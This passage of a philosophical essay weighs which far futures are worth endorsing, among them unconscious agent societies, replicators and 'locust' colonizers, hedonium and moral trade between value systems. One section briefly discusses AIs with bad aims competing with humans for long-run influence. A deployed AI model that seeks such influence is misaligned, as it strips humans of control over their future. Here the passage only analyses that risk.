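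Knowledge may be a better reason to endorse a civilization without consciousness, since unconscious researchers could settle every open question in mathematics. But if a machine in a cave on an empty planet printed true theorems forever, few people would think the planet much better for it, even if the theorems were deep. Achievement raises a similar doubt. We admire a climber partly because the climb was frightening and exhausting, and an unconscious machine can't feel fear or exhaustion.

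The strongest candidate is probably an idealization that counts each satisfied preference equally, whether or not anyone feels anything. It could place enormous value on a society of unconscious agents. Suppose a billion such agents live around each of 100 billion stars, or 10^20 in total. Conscious people each need twice as many resources, so the same stars could support 5 × 10^19 of them. A third option is a single town of 10,000 conscious people who have good lives and never expand. All three societies last equally long. A conscious life is worth 1, an unconscious agent's existence is worth w, and a society's value is the sum of the values of its members' lives.

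| Worth of one unconscious agent (w) | Total worth of the unconscious society | Better than the town? | Share of best attainable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 0 |
| 0.000001 | 10^14 | yes | 0.000002 |
| 0.01 | 10^18 | yes | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 × 10^19 | yes | 0.5 |
| 1 | 10^20 | yes | 1 |

The unconscious society ranks above the town whenever w is greater than 10^−16. So even if unconscious goods are negligible, as Moore thought, they can still outweigh the town if they add up without limit. To prefer the town, someone has to hold that unconscious goods are worth exactly nothing, that their total value has a low limit, or that other goods count only in conscious lives. Most people would probably choose the town, even on reflection, which suggests that their values include one of these views.

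On this additive view, beating the town shows little, since the town gets only about 2 × 10^−16 of the best attainable value. The right-hand column is more informative about endorsement. At t = 0.01, an idealization can endorse the unconscious society if it gives an unconscious agent at least 1/200 of the weight it gives a person. At t = 0.5, the agent needs at least a quarter of that weight. Someone who thinks consciousness makes no difference to welfare would give the two equal weight, and would rank the unconscious society best because it uses resources more efficiently.

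It is hard to rule out every such idealization as unreasonable. Goldstein, Kirk-Giannini and Levy are alive today and reached their views by argument, and none of them had to drop all human concerns for a simpler theory, as Nora did. They don't claim that a galaxy of unconscious agents would be better than a conscious one, but someone could reach that conclusion from similar premises without an obvious mistake. On the generous standard, then, a society of unconscious agents with aims and friendships of a sort might lie inside the limit. Bostrom's modules could lie inside it only if someone valued an economy's complexity or output for its own sake, even though it served nobody. That view is much rarer, and Bostrom notes that most of us don't hold it about today's companies and states.

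Uncertainty has a similar effect to a small positive w. Chalmers says that even a one-in-a-thousand chance that zombies matter as much as chickens would make it reasonable to save a thousand zombies instead of one chicken. Full information might tell an idealized judge how the unconscious agents work without making her certain that they don't matter. If she thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that each of them matters as much as a person, and simply multiplies probability by value, the unconscious society has an expected score of about 0.002. She would then choose it over the town, but she would much rather fill the same stars with conscious people.

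## Are descendants who only replicate the lower limit?

In a scenario that Bostrom calls "All-Work-And-No-Fun", competition leaves our descendants conscious but eliminates nearly everything that people enjoy. They no longer joke, dance, fall in love or talk about philosophy, and they work without a break at drab, repetitive tasks that improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Some of them may still want time off, but selection would favour any variant that didn't. That process ends in a replication-maximizer, an agent that values only its own growth, copying or resource use.

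A universe full of agents that only replicate seems a natural lower limit of acceptable change, since it is hard to see what more could be lost. Whether it is the lower limit depends on how selection could produce these agents and what their world would contain.

### Why play might stop paying

People who wanted as many children as possible would spend their free time donating sperm or eggs, but hardly anyone does. Bostrom calls this mismatch between people's desires and reproductive success an evolutionary disequilibrium, and it may not last. Hutterite women, whose Christian community opposes birth control, averaged about nine children each in the mid-twentieth century, and beliefs like theirs could spread faster than any gene.

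The disequilibrium doesn't explain play and art, because people danced and adorned themselves long before contraception. These activities may have signaled fitness, but Bostrom doubts that descendants would still need such signals. Many displays in nature attract mates, and uploads can copy themselves without mates. Descendants may also have easier ways to prove their qualities. Lenders already judge wealth by bank statements rather than wristwatches, and if an auditing firm could inspect an upload's mind, writing sonnets would be a very inefficient way to show intelligence.

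Even if costly signals survive, we may not value them. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest publicly destroyed large amounts of their own wealth to outdo their rivals, and young men join gang fights partly to look dangerous. The hope that competition will protect art as a signal is therefore much weaker than it first appears. This doesn't show that art would disappear, since perhaps the only way an auditor could measure originality is to ask someone to invent something.

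### Growing richer and losing anyway

Suppose that replicators, like the outsourcers who displaced the hobbyists, start with 1% of a civilization's resources. They reinvest everything, so their holdings grow by 3% a year. The other 99% belongs to eudaemonic agents, Bostrom's term for agents that keep consciousness and the activities they enjoy for their own sake. They spend part of their income on concerts and long lunches, and their holdings grow by only 2% a year. The replicators own half of everything after n years, when

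0.01 × 1.03^n = 0.99 × 1.02^n

n = ln 99 / ln(1.03 / 1.02) ≈ 471

| Years | Replicators' share | Eudaemonic agents' resources (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 |
| 100 | 2.6% | 7 |
| 250 | 10% | 141 |
| 471 | 50% | about 11,000 |
| 1,000 | 99.4% | about 400 million |

The eudaemonic agents get richer every year while their share shrinks almost to nothing. Bostrom therefore distinguishes two senses of being outcompeted. A species can lose its resources to a rival and die out, or it can survive, perhaps with no fall in numbers, as an ever smaller part of the whole. He thinks the second would still be a disaster, because the replicators would use up space, sunlight and matter that others could have used better.

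Whether descendants who only replicate are the lower limit depends on how value grows with resources. If only 10,000 times the starting resources are within reach, growth stops after about 438 years, and the eudaemonic agents hold 58% of everything. If a million times the starting resources are within reach, growth stops after about 616 years, and the eudaemonic agents hold about 20%. A judge who thinks value is proportional to resources would score these futures at about 0.58 and 0.20, and would score a future with astronomically more resources close to 0. But in both cases the eudaemonic agents end up thousands of times richer than they started, so a judge who thinks each additional good life adds less value than the one before might be quite satisfied.

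Both calculations assume that the replicators respect property. Bostrom thinks they might instead rob the eudaemonic agents openly or get the laws changed. But he doubts that war would have to wipe out all the eudaemonic agents. There would probably be many factions rather than two, and advanced minds might be able to prove that they had permanently committed to an alliance. Eudaemonic agents who joined the winning side early could then be safe forever.

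Constant growth is also unrealistic because a civilization that has used up its own solar system can only expand outwards, and no faster than light. The volume of a sphere expanding at the speed of light grows by about 3% a year when the sphere is 100 years old, but by only 0.03% a year when it is 10,000 years old. Nobody can then outgrow a neighbour by one percentage point a year, and reaching the next star first matters most.

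### Burning the cosmic commons

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models what colonists would be like after a very long race of this kind. He mainly aims to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens, but suggests that the model may also describe our descendants.

His colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star, grow there for a while, and launch seeds towards others. Whoever lands first gets the oasis, because it is hard to see how anyone could enforce a claim to a place nobody has reached. Colonists' aims differ, or can come to differ, and each colony chooses its own strategy. The race goes on long enough for the fastest strategy to take over the front.

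Let R be the resources that a colony has when it launches its seeds, F the cost of its launching site, C the cost of each seed, and A the number of seeds it has to launch for one to survive the journey on average. The expected number of surviving seeds is then

G = (R − F) / (C × A)

Hanson's first result is that G must equal 1 at a stable front. However many seeds a colony launches, on average only one founds another colony.

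Suppose instead that G is 2. A colony grows for 100 years, then sends 1,000 seeds at half the speed of light to a star 10 light years away, and two survive. Assume that resources double every ten years, and ignore the launching site. A more impatient colony could then leave after 90 years with 500 seeds, and one would survive. Each hop would take its lineage 110 years instead of 120, so after a million years it would be the new front, about 7,600 light years ahead. Other lineages could overtake it in the same way, until none had any surplus left to give up for speed.

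Colonists who stayed an extra year to enjoy themselves would fall behind in the same way, unless their enjoyment sped up the next launch. Hanson concludes that colonists at the front would value mainly whatever keeps them there. They would also accept far fewer seeds to make each one tougher. If the risk of destruction is the same for every light year, a trillion ordinary seeds are worth as much as a million seeds that are twice as penetrating.

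Hanson compares the front to a wildfire that turns the kindling to ash but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Collecting most of a star's light, for example, might take too long to interest colonists in a hurry. The replicators in this model could therefore leave a great deal behind, and Hanson allows that slower waves of colonists might follow and use it. A second wave that starts from the same place at 79% of the speed reaches about half the volume of the first, since 0.79³ ≈ 0.49. Some of those later colonists might be eudaemonic. Hanson says he has not modelled slower waves carefully, but they weaken the inference that a front made up of replicators leads to a universe full of them.

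The result also depends on how far seeds fly. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops and therefore pass through many generations, which gives selection time to work. At 10 light years per hop, they need a million generations to cross 10 million light years. Probes that flew straight to distant galaxies would need only a few, and would be much more likely to keep their original values. Hanson (2008) adds that the mix of personalities among colonists will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Life on Earth has only ever coordinated locally, within a body or a tribe.

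### Locusts

Coordination can prevent a wasteful race if every racer considers the race wasteful. Carlsmith argues that it fails against what he calls "locust-like" value systems, whose holders want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible and have no other use for the resources.

Suppose two colonizers can divide 100 galaxies. If they race, each claims 50. Most colonizers would burn 40 of these as fuel and use the other 10 for whatever they care about. If both agree to go slowly, each still claims 50 but burns only 5.

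| Colonizer | What it gets if both race | What it gets if both go slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Eudaemonic agents | 10 galaxies of good lives | 45 galaxies of good lives |
| Paperclip maximizer | 10 galaxies of paperclips | 45 galaxies of paperclips |
| Locusts | 50 galaxies burned | 5 galaxies burned |

The eudaemonic agents and the paperclip maximizer want incompatible things, but both gain from a truce. The locusts lose from one because they want to burn galaxies. They also lose from a truce in an arms race because they enjoy building weapons.

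This may be a little too pessimistic. If locusts care about the total amount they consume, the eudaemonic agents could offer them 55 galaxies to burn in exchange for leaving the other 45 alone. Both sides would do better than in the race, as long as they could enforce the agreement. A deal is impossible only if the locusts value speed or conquest so highly that no amount of fuel would compensate them for giving it up. Unfortunately, a long race like Hanson's would tend to select for locusts with those values.

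Locusts also threaten a hopeful idea about competition. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) assumes that for any strategy an AI with bad aims could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has a comparable strategy that would gain them about as much "flexible influence", which they could later use for any purpose. Suppose that such AIs control 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. Christiano reports an argument by Jessica Taylor that if the humans divide into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AIs, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much influence as the AIs, leaving humans with 99% of the influence over the future.

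The eudaemonic agents in the growth example could copy the replicators' strategy by cancelling the concerts and reinvesting everything. They would then also grow by 3% a year, and keep their 99%. A thousand years of austerity would be a small sacrifice, because it is only a millionth of a billion-year future. Space colonists could likewise expand as fast as any replicator, and build a good civilization only when there was nothing left to claim. Their probes would have to carry instructions for doing this, but the instructions would weigh almost nothing compared with the engines. Even if they slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, it would fall only a hundredth of a light year behind over 10 billion light years.

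The plan fails if the winning strategy uses up the resources the colonists were saving. Carlsmith imagines burning a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone can copy this strategy, but those who do will have very little left at the end of the race to build good lives with.

Patience may be a problem even without locusts. A lineage that postpones its concerts for a million years has to keep wanting them all that time, while selection would favour colonists who had come to love the race itself. Carlsmith describes this as a general pressure, because valuing useful things for their own sake can be a competitive advantage. He adds that good agents may also be held back by scruples about lying, by having frail biological humans to protect, and by spending resources on preventing value drift when their rivals don't.

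People may also make mistakes that an AI would exploit, as Wei Dai points out in a comment on Christiano's essay. Christiano had suggested that if people care less about the distant future than AIs do, the AIs gain only a one-time advantage. Dai replies that this advantage could still lose us much of the universe's potential value. Christiano accepted in reply that people might hand their resources to AIs with bad aims because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

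How much locusts could take depends partly on whether it is easier to attack a star system or to defend one. A reader who commented on Carlsmith's talk thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in most respects, and estimated that letting locusts loose would lose about 20% of the value of the future in expectation. Carlsmith says he isn't an expert and is surprised at how confident other people are about war in space.

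### Does winning make them worthy?

Replicators without any joy would not deserve their victory even by the standard of Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who coined "survival of the fittest". He argued in *The Data of Ethics* (1879) that better conduct is more evolved conduct, which does most to increase life in oneself, one's offspring and one's neighbours. But he also held that life is worth having only if it brings more pleasure than pain, and he expected evolution to produce people who help others gladly.

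Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, thought that evolution was carrying life towards a final union with God, which he called the Omega Point. Carlsmith recalls that Teilhard dismissed the danger of an asteroid strike because he thought God clearly wanted us to reach the Omega Point. The contemporary philosopher Nick Land comes closer to admiring the locusts. On Carlsmith's account, Land thinks capitalism already tends towards the pursuit of power for its own sake, and he is drawn to the idea of an intelligence that grows because it must think.

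Moore argued against Spencer in *Principia Ethica* that the survival of the fittest means only the survival of those fittest to survive, and that whether they are any good is a further question. Thomas Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, had made much the same point in 1893, noting that if our hemisphere grew cold again, the fittest plants might be lichens. Bostrom imagines a plague that kills every mammal. The pathogens would have proved fitter than we are, but nobody would think this a good outcome.

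These replies refute the claim that success and goodness are the same thing, but they leave open whether anyone values success for its own sake. A person alive today might admire strength above all else and still do so after a century of reflection. On the generous standard, where one idealization is enough, that person's values could endorse the locusts. Bostrom's plague is a good test of such a person. If he dislikes the idea of a planet taken over by microbes, he doesn't admire survival as such. He probably admires intelligence or daring, and would care whether the locusts had any.

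### What competition might leave behind

Locusts would probably be intelligent, since they would have to build spaceships, and Carlsmith expects a locust civilization to keep trying to become cleverer. When someone in his audience objected that a simple blight might spread just as well, he agreed that this was possible but thought a blight would struggle against clever rivals or new problems. A blight could also spread quickly only until it meets something that can stop it.

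Cooperation could also survive, since a colony whose members cheated each other would launch fewer seeds. But locusts would cooperate only with useful partners, and would have no reason to be kind to anyone too weak to help or harm them. Consciousness would survive too if it comes with intelligence. Carlsmith is more doubtful that pleasure would survive, though agents that still have preferences might enjoy satisfying them.

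A locust world might also be more varied than a galaxy of paperclips. Carlsmith observes that competitiveness has no single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses on land. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, none of them can take over completely, and the result may look more like an ecosystem. He suggests that people might feel about it roughly as they feel about wild nature, which has its attractions and its horrors. An idealization that values intelligence and variety might give such a world 0.05 or even 0.2, which would pass a threshold of 0.01.

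Optimists go further and expect competition to produce values we would recognize. Human affection, fairness and humour came out of a long history of competition, so this has happened at least once. Markets also reward people who give others what they want. When an audience member raised the point about markets, Carlsmith replied that markets respond to those who can pay. Unconscious agents that wanted staples could trade with agents that wanted paperclips, and the market would efficiently supply both.

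The human record is also less encouraging than it looks. Fairness developed mostly between people of similar power, and farm animals have not benefited much from it. Bostrom argues that we should expect to see a history of progress even if progress is very rare. Suppose that life on 99.9% of inhabited planets dies out before anyone can think about evolution. The thinkers on the remaining 0.1% would all look back on a steady rise from simple cells to beings like themselves, and some would conclude that the rise was inevitable. We naturally approve of the values evolution gave us, because we judge them by those same values, and the locusts would approve of theirs for the same reason.

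### A future that nobody chose

Perhaps nobody would ever decide to create a world like this. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls a future "evolutionary" if competition makes the world develop in a direction that almost no one would have chosen.

Assadi's example from the past is farming. On one popular account, farmers displaced hunter-gatherers because farming feeds more people on the same land, so farming communities grew faster and could win wars. Farmers also had more infectious disease, and slavery spread with them. Each family may have made sensible decisions, but together they produced a way of life that few foragers would have wanted. Assadi admits that we have no memoirs from the time, but he thinks the account is plausible enough to make us worry that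 it could happen again.

He means that people would not have chosen the outcome beforehand. Those who live in it may still be happy with it, because societies tend to work better when their members like the way things are. In the all-work scenario, workers who loved drudgery would probably outcompete those who hated it, so the drudges might eventually say, sincerely, that they had the best life imaginable. Like the vampires' enthusiasm, their contentment wouldn't be evidence that we would have chosen those lives for them.

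Assadi also separates whether anyone chose a future from whether it is good. An idealized forager in 10,000 BC might have been appalled by the next several thousand years of epidemics and slavery but impressed by modern Norway. If we had asked him to endorse or reject farming, his answer would have depended on how far ahead he looked.

The last two centuries seem to be an exception, since the world economy has grown faster than its population and people have been able to spend more and more on things that don't help them reproduce. Hanson calls this period the "dreamtime". Assadi gives a reason to think it may end. If the laws of nature are fixed, there is probably a best way to grow food or cool a room, so technical progress must eventually slow down, while minds that can copy themselves could multiply very quickly. In a poorer world, there would be much less room for useless beliefs and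 customs, but useful ones might survive. In one example from the Hear This Idea interview, hunters in Canada used bones to divine where the caribou would be. This in effect made their choice random, so the animals couldn't learn where to expect them.

### Worse than an empty universe

Replicators that feel nothing and make nothing of value score 0, the same as extinction. A future full of misery, like that of the torturers, scores lower.

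Competition could produce misery without anyone wanting it. Carlsmith suggests that the most competitive strategy might involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, and that some agents might avoid even thinking about this. Egg farming is a small present-day example. Farmers caged hens because it was cheaper, not out of cruelty, and those who gave their birds more room had to charge more. Fear and pain have long been effective ways to make animals act, and nothing guarantees that a kinder method would take fewer resources for every kind of mind.

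Even a tiny proportion of miserable lives could make a locust civilization worse than an empty universe. Suppose it has 10^20 members and one in a million has a life as bad as a good human life is good. That makes 100 trillion miserable lives. If the other lives are worth nothing, the civilization's total value is far below zero. If each of them is worth more than about a millionth of a good human life, the total is positive, provided that the good can make up for the bad, which some people deny.

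Descendants who only replicate don't mark the lower limit. We can infer little about an agent's life from the fact that it values only replication, and worlds run by such agents could be worth well below 0 or somewhat above it. Sadists who wanted to create as much pain as possible would care about something besides growth, yet their future would be the worst of all.

Bostrom thinks that if competition would otherwise lead to a world without eudaemonic agents, only a "singleton" could prevent it. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, which could be a democratic world government or even a moral code that everyone upholds. It wouldn't have to abolish replicators, some of which might be useful. It could tax them and subsidize eudaemonic agents, so that agents who enjoyed concerts did best in at least some places. A single country that tried this would fall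 behind its rivals.

Carlsmith agrees that the best futures would need considerable constraint on competition, at least against locusts, but he finds this frightening. It reminds him of the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. A world government could be stupid or stagnant, and Bostrom concedes that a singleton might make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

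How much of that risk is worth taking depends on how bad the replicators' world would be. Suppose successful control leads to a future that scores 0.8, and permanent tyranny scores −1. If the alternative is a lively locust world that scores 0.05, control is the better gamble only if the chance of tyranny is below about 42%. If the alternative is a world of suffering that scores −0.5, the threshold rises to about 72%.

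## Would a universe filled with simple pleasure be a success?

A world government that had brought the replicators under control might decide to make the universe as happy as possible. It could do this by building hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources, and nothing else. The researcher Carl Shulman coined the word in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012). The EA Forum's *Hedonium* entry distinguishes it from "utilitronium", which can mean matter devoted to anything a moral theory treats as valuable in itself, such as satisfied preferences.

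Suppose a woman has just heard by telephone that her missing son is alive. An engineer who wanted to reproduce her joy would need a mind in the right state, but no son and no telephone. He could run the same ten seconds in a loop, then save computing power by deleting the mind's memories of the son and its knowledge of language, as long as the joy remained. The result would be hedonium, joy about nothing in particular, and he could fill galaxies with it.

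Total hedonistic utilitarianism, which adds up all pleasure and subtracts all pain, ranks this universe first. It depends on ethical hedonism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* entry defines as the view that only pleasure has value and only pain has disvalue. Pluralists believe in several basic goods, and Pummer (2017) notes that most of them accept that pleasure is good for people but think other things are too. Both sides therefore see some good in this universe, but a typical pluralist thinks nearly everything else of value is missing.

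### The case for producing pleasure efficiently

The argument for hedonium is that pleasure is good, and twice as much of it is twice as good. Since our descendants will have finite resources, on this view they should turn them into pleasure as efficiently as they can.

Valuing goods other than pleasure is not enough to avoid this conclusion. Suppose the same matter can either support one rich life, with one unit of pleasure and nine units of other goods such as friendship and knowledge, or become hedonium that yields 1,000 units of pleasure. A pluralist who adds up the units scores the life at 10 and the hedonium at 1,000. If engineers could mass-produce friendship or knowledge too, she should fill the universe with whichever good yields the most units from the same matter, which would be just as monotonous. To reject hedonium, she has to think that each extra unit of pleasure adds less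 value than the one before, or that pleasure is worth little without other goods.

Shulman gives reasons to think that the gap in efficiency could be enormous. The Sun produces vastly more energy than all life on Earth uses, and animal nervous systems use only a part of that. Efficient computers could run copies of those nervous systems much more cheaply, and programmers could strip the copies down to whatever produces pleasure. Engineers could also make "dolorium", which produces as much pain as possible. Shulman concludes that hedonistic utilitarians can ignore almost everything else in a galaxy, and estimate its net pleasure as

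h × H − d × D

where h and d are the energy spent on hedonium and dolorium, and H and D are the pleasure and pain that they produce per joule.

His default guess is that H equals D, meaning that hedonium produces as much pleasure per joule as dolorium produces pain. Animals may feel more intense pain than pleasure because a deadly injury reduces their expected offspring far more than one act of sex increases it, but hedonium doesn't have to motivate an animal. If he is right, a universe with 99 joules of hedonium for every joule of dolorium is nearly as good as pure hedonium. If dolorium instead produces 100 times as much pain per joule as hedonium produces pleasure, that universe is worse than an empty one.

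The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) doubts that the comparison means anything yet. Comparing the energy-efficiency of fear and pride, for example, would require a unit of each, and nobody has one. Psychologists could try to count just noticeable differences in pleasure, but a machine that produced as many of these as possible might seem to score highly on this measure without being ecstatic. Knutsson also points out that hedonium would maximize the sum of pleasure, not its intensity. If one joule could produce either a single ecstasy worth 50 units or 100 faint pleasures worth one unit each, a utilitarian would choose the faint pleasures. A universe of hedonium might therefore contain no pleasure more intense than the comfort of a warm bath.

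The Center for Reducing Suffering describes an Epicurean view on which pleasure reaches its limit when pain is completely absent, so no pleasure exceeds perfect contentment. Someone who accepts this view would probably see little reason to fill an empty galaxy with hedonium, since nobody there is in pain either.

One reader worried more about torture than about lost bliss. Shulman replied that a fully informed version of the reader, who had felt both extremes, would probably worry less. This appeal to idealization has a familiar weakness, because someone who had felt the most intense pleasure possible might want nothing else afterwards. Her testimony would then resemble that of Paul's vampires.

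### Would you plug in?

The best-known argument against hedonism is a thought experiment by Robert Nozick. In its 1989 version, friendly aliens offer you a machine that can give you any experiences you like for the rest of your life. You could feel that you were writing a great poem or loving someone who loved you, and you would forget that you had plugged in. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you outside. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and concluded that they care about more than how their lives feel.

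Most people refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, Dan Weijers gave participants Nozick's original 1974 version, which offers two years of experiences at a time, and 84% preferred reality. In a shorter version by Hindriks and Douven, 71% did. A natural explanation is that contact with reality is good in itself, though these results don't prove it.

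Felipe De Brigard tested another explanation, status quo bias, the tendency to prefer one's current situation. He asked students to imagine learning that they were already in a machine, and to choose between staying and leaving. In one version only 13% chose to leave, but this is limited evidence of the bias because a much worse life awaited them outside. When the life outside was better or unspecified, the students divided fairly evenly, though more should have left if people cared strongly about reality for its own sake. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still argues that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain why people usually refuse to enter the machine.

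Weijers tried to remove status quo bias by asking about a stranger who had already spent half her life in a machine and had enjoyed most of her best experiences there. In this version, 55% chose pleasure. Support for reality was 40 percentage points lower than in Nozick's version. In Weijers' comparisons, 12 of these points came from neutralizing the status quo, 12 from choosing for a stranger, and 16 from removing irrelevant details. So status quo bias accounts for less than a third of the change.

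Many participants also ignored the rules of the thought experiment. About a third of those who refused Weijers' offer of Nozick's machine worried about things the story excludes, such as the machine breaking down. In a study by Guido Löhr, philosophers were no better than other people at following the rules, and one said he refused because his girlfriend would be sad.

Roger Crisp and Eden Lin avoid some of these problems by comparing two lives that feel exactly the same. In Crisp's version, one person writes a great novel and makes scientific discoveries, while the other only seems to do so inside a machine. Most people seem to think the first life is better. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply that the real novelist also helps others, which makes her life morally better without making it better for her.

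This reply matters less when deciding whether to endorse a future. Nozick asked what is good for the person in the machine, so the encyclopedia can reasonably treat concern for one's dependants as distorting the answer. Someone judging a whole civilization may care whether its members do anything for each other, and has no reason to set that concern aside.

Hedonium also lacks things that the machine provides, such as varied days and the experience of having friends. Someone who would happily plug in might therefore still dislike hedonium, because she wants the experience of a whole life and not just its most pleasant part. But the experiments suggest that many people care only weakly about whether their experiences are real, and that some idealizations of present values would give this concern little weight.

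### Does a second copy add anything?

Hedonium would probably consist of identical pieces, because if one design produces the most pleasure, using any other would be wasteful. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences, a view he calls Duplication, or share one, a view he calls Unification.

He defends Duplication partly by considering pain. If Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would add no pain, and torturing someone might do no harm if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed elsewhere. The universe may well be infinite, and if it is, every possible human brain state almost certainly occurs somewhere. Unification would then imply that nothing we did could cause any pain or pleasure.

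Bostrom also argues that Unification would undermine science. In an infinite universe, some unlucky observers will measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang as 3.1 kelvin when it is really 2.7. We can trust our reading of 2.7 because far more observers get the right result than the wrong one. Under Unification, identical experiences would count only once, so the right result would be no more common than the wrong one.

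These are good arguments for Duplication, though hedonism doesn't depend on it. If Unification were true, a hedonist could still multiply pleasure by making each piece of hedonium feel slightly different. But Duplication has a strange consequence. Bostrom imagines a conscious computer with copper wires. Someone splits every wire and component in half lengthwise and insulates the halves from each other, which creates two computers running the same program and so, given Duplication, two streams of experience. Since the strength of the current doesn't affect the program, a designer could double a galaxy's pleasure just by slicing its wires, and keep doubling it until they became too thin to work reliably. Bostrom argues that at that stage there can even be a fractional number of identical experiences.

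Many people will doubt that slicing the wires doubles the value of the galaxy. They can accept that there are twice as many experiences and still deny that the new ones add as much value as the old. That denial is easier to believe about joy than about pain. Hardly anyone would tell a tortured prisoner that her suffering matters less because someone else is suffering in exactly the same way.

Valuing variety doesn't completely avoid the problem of an infinite universe, though. If every possible human experience already occurs somewhere, our descendants can't add to the variety of human experience in the universe. Someone who wants them to live varied lives has to care about variety within their civilization, or within the region they can affect.

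### One happy life, repeated

Monotony is a problem for non-hedonists too. Suppose a life's value depends on friendship, knowledge, achievement and joy, and the value of a universe is the sum of the values of its lives. If one kind of life yields the most value per unit of resources, replacing any other kind with it raises the total. The best universe then contains only copies of that life, or of the smallest community in which people can live it.

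The community might be Nora's town. Engineers could build billions of identical planets, and on each one Nora loves her sons, sings in the choir and treats people fairly. Her friends are real, and what she believes about her world is true. Learning about the other planets might unsettle her, but nothing in her day would go worse. Anyone who objects to this future has to value differences between lives for their own sake, as well as whatever makes each life good.

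| Future | Joy | Real friends and knowledge | Variety within a life | Variety between lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied civilizations | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Copies of Nora's town | yes | yes | yes | only within the town |
| Everyone in an experience machine | yes | mostly no | yes | yes |
| Hedonium | yes | no | no | no |

Concern for reality counts against the machines but not against Nora's copies, while concern for variety between lives counts against the copies but not the machines. Both concerns count against hedonium, so a pluralist could endorse either of the other simplified futures and still reject hedonium.

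Forethought adds that someone might want such a future for selfish reasons. A person could want 2,000 blissful copies of himself twice as much as 1,000. A universe filled with one person's copies may therefore result from vanity rather than an impartial theory of value, though a hedonist would value it just as much as a universe of other beings who felt the same pleasure.

### Dividing the universe

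Hedonists and pluralists may be able to compromise by dividing the universe. If our descendants turned 99% of the 20 billion galaxies within reach into hedonium, 200 million would remain for varied civilizations with friends, jokes, music and arguments.

For a linear hedonist, value is proportional to the resources devoted to hedonium, and ordinary lives count for practically nothing. Suppose that a pluralist whose values level off values n million galaxies of varied civilizations at n / (n + 1) and considers hedonium neither good nor bad. The first million galaxies then provide half of the greatest possible value, and 200 million provide 200/201 of it. The right-hand column of the table is for a pluralist whose values never level off.

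| Universe | Linear hedonist | Pluralist whose values level off | Linear pluralist |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hedonium | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 99% hedonium, 1% varied | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.01 |
| Half and half | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| All varied civilizations | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The hedonist and the pluralist whose values level off both endorse the 99% universe even at t = 0.95, although each gives the other's pure world a score at or near 0. In a similar example from Forethought, people with common-sense values get the Milky Way, and total utilitarians get every other reachable galaxy.

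A text on HedWeb, the website of the transhumanist philosopher David Pearce, describes much the same scenario, with thinking and feeling beings in a sphere around us and a sea of hedonium beyond. According to the text, negative utilitarians could also accept this if no new experience in the region was worse than neutral.

The result depends on the pluralist not minding hedonium. Suppose she finds it slightly repulsive, so that each galaxy of it subtracts a billionth of the greatest possible value, and this dislike never levels off. The 19.8 billion galaxies of hedonium then subtract 19.8 times the greatest possible value, and the mixture is far worse than extinction by her standards.

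### Moral trade

Both sides might endorse the mixture but still fail to reach an agreement to create it. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) studies exchanges that are possible only because people have different moral views. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares about farm animals, and her friend Paul cares about global poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives 1% of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world is better for it.

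Ord considers a trade possible only if both parties prefer it to the default, which is what would happen without an agreement. Suppose that by default hedonists and pluralists would compete for the universe, with the winner taking all of it, and that the pluralists would win with probability p. If each side goes by its expected score, the contest is worth p to the pluralists and 1 − p to the hedonists. The 99% universe is worth 0.995 to the pluralists and 0.99 to the hedonists, so both prefer it unless one side is almost certain to win, which here means that p is below 0.01 or above 0.995.

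The bargain is harder if each side already owns half of the galaxies. The pluralists then score almost 1 without a deal, and would lose about 0.005 by giving up nearly everything they own. Ord suggests side payments for cases like this. Forethought mentions several that the pluralists might accept, such as nearby galaxies, star systems with rocky planets, or resources they could use sooner. Hedonists can build hedonium anywhere, so they might lose very little by giving these up.

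People with different values can sometimes do better by making something they all value than by dividing resources. Forethought calls such things "hybrid goods" and gives the example of a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise, which could please hedonists and people who care about wisdom. Two sides with linear views would both prefer such a society to an equal split only if each thinks it is more than half as good as the best use of the same resources. If hedonium is as efficient as Shulman suspects, wise beings would probably produce a tiny fraction of its pleasure per joule, so a linear hedonist would rather have half of the galaxies.

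### When bargains fail

Trade helps much less when both views are linear. In the table, a linear hedonist and a linear pluralist can each have half of what they want, or one can get more while the other gets less. Similar values can reduce the gains from trade further. Forethought imagines Annie and Bob, who both value worship but want to worship different gods, and Claudia, who cares about the environment. Annie can probably gain more by trading with Claudia than with Bob, because no act of worship would suit both her and Bob.

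Linear views may also become more common as people get richer. Someone with a billion times today's wealth soon runs out of comforts to buy, and may spend the rest on things he never tires of, such as hedonium, more galaxies or more shrines to himself. Forethought's rough guess is that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the whole population. If only one person in 1,000 were an altruist, about 99% of people with linear preferences would not be altruists.

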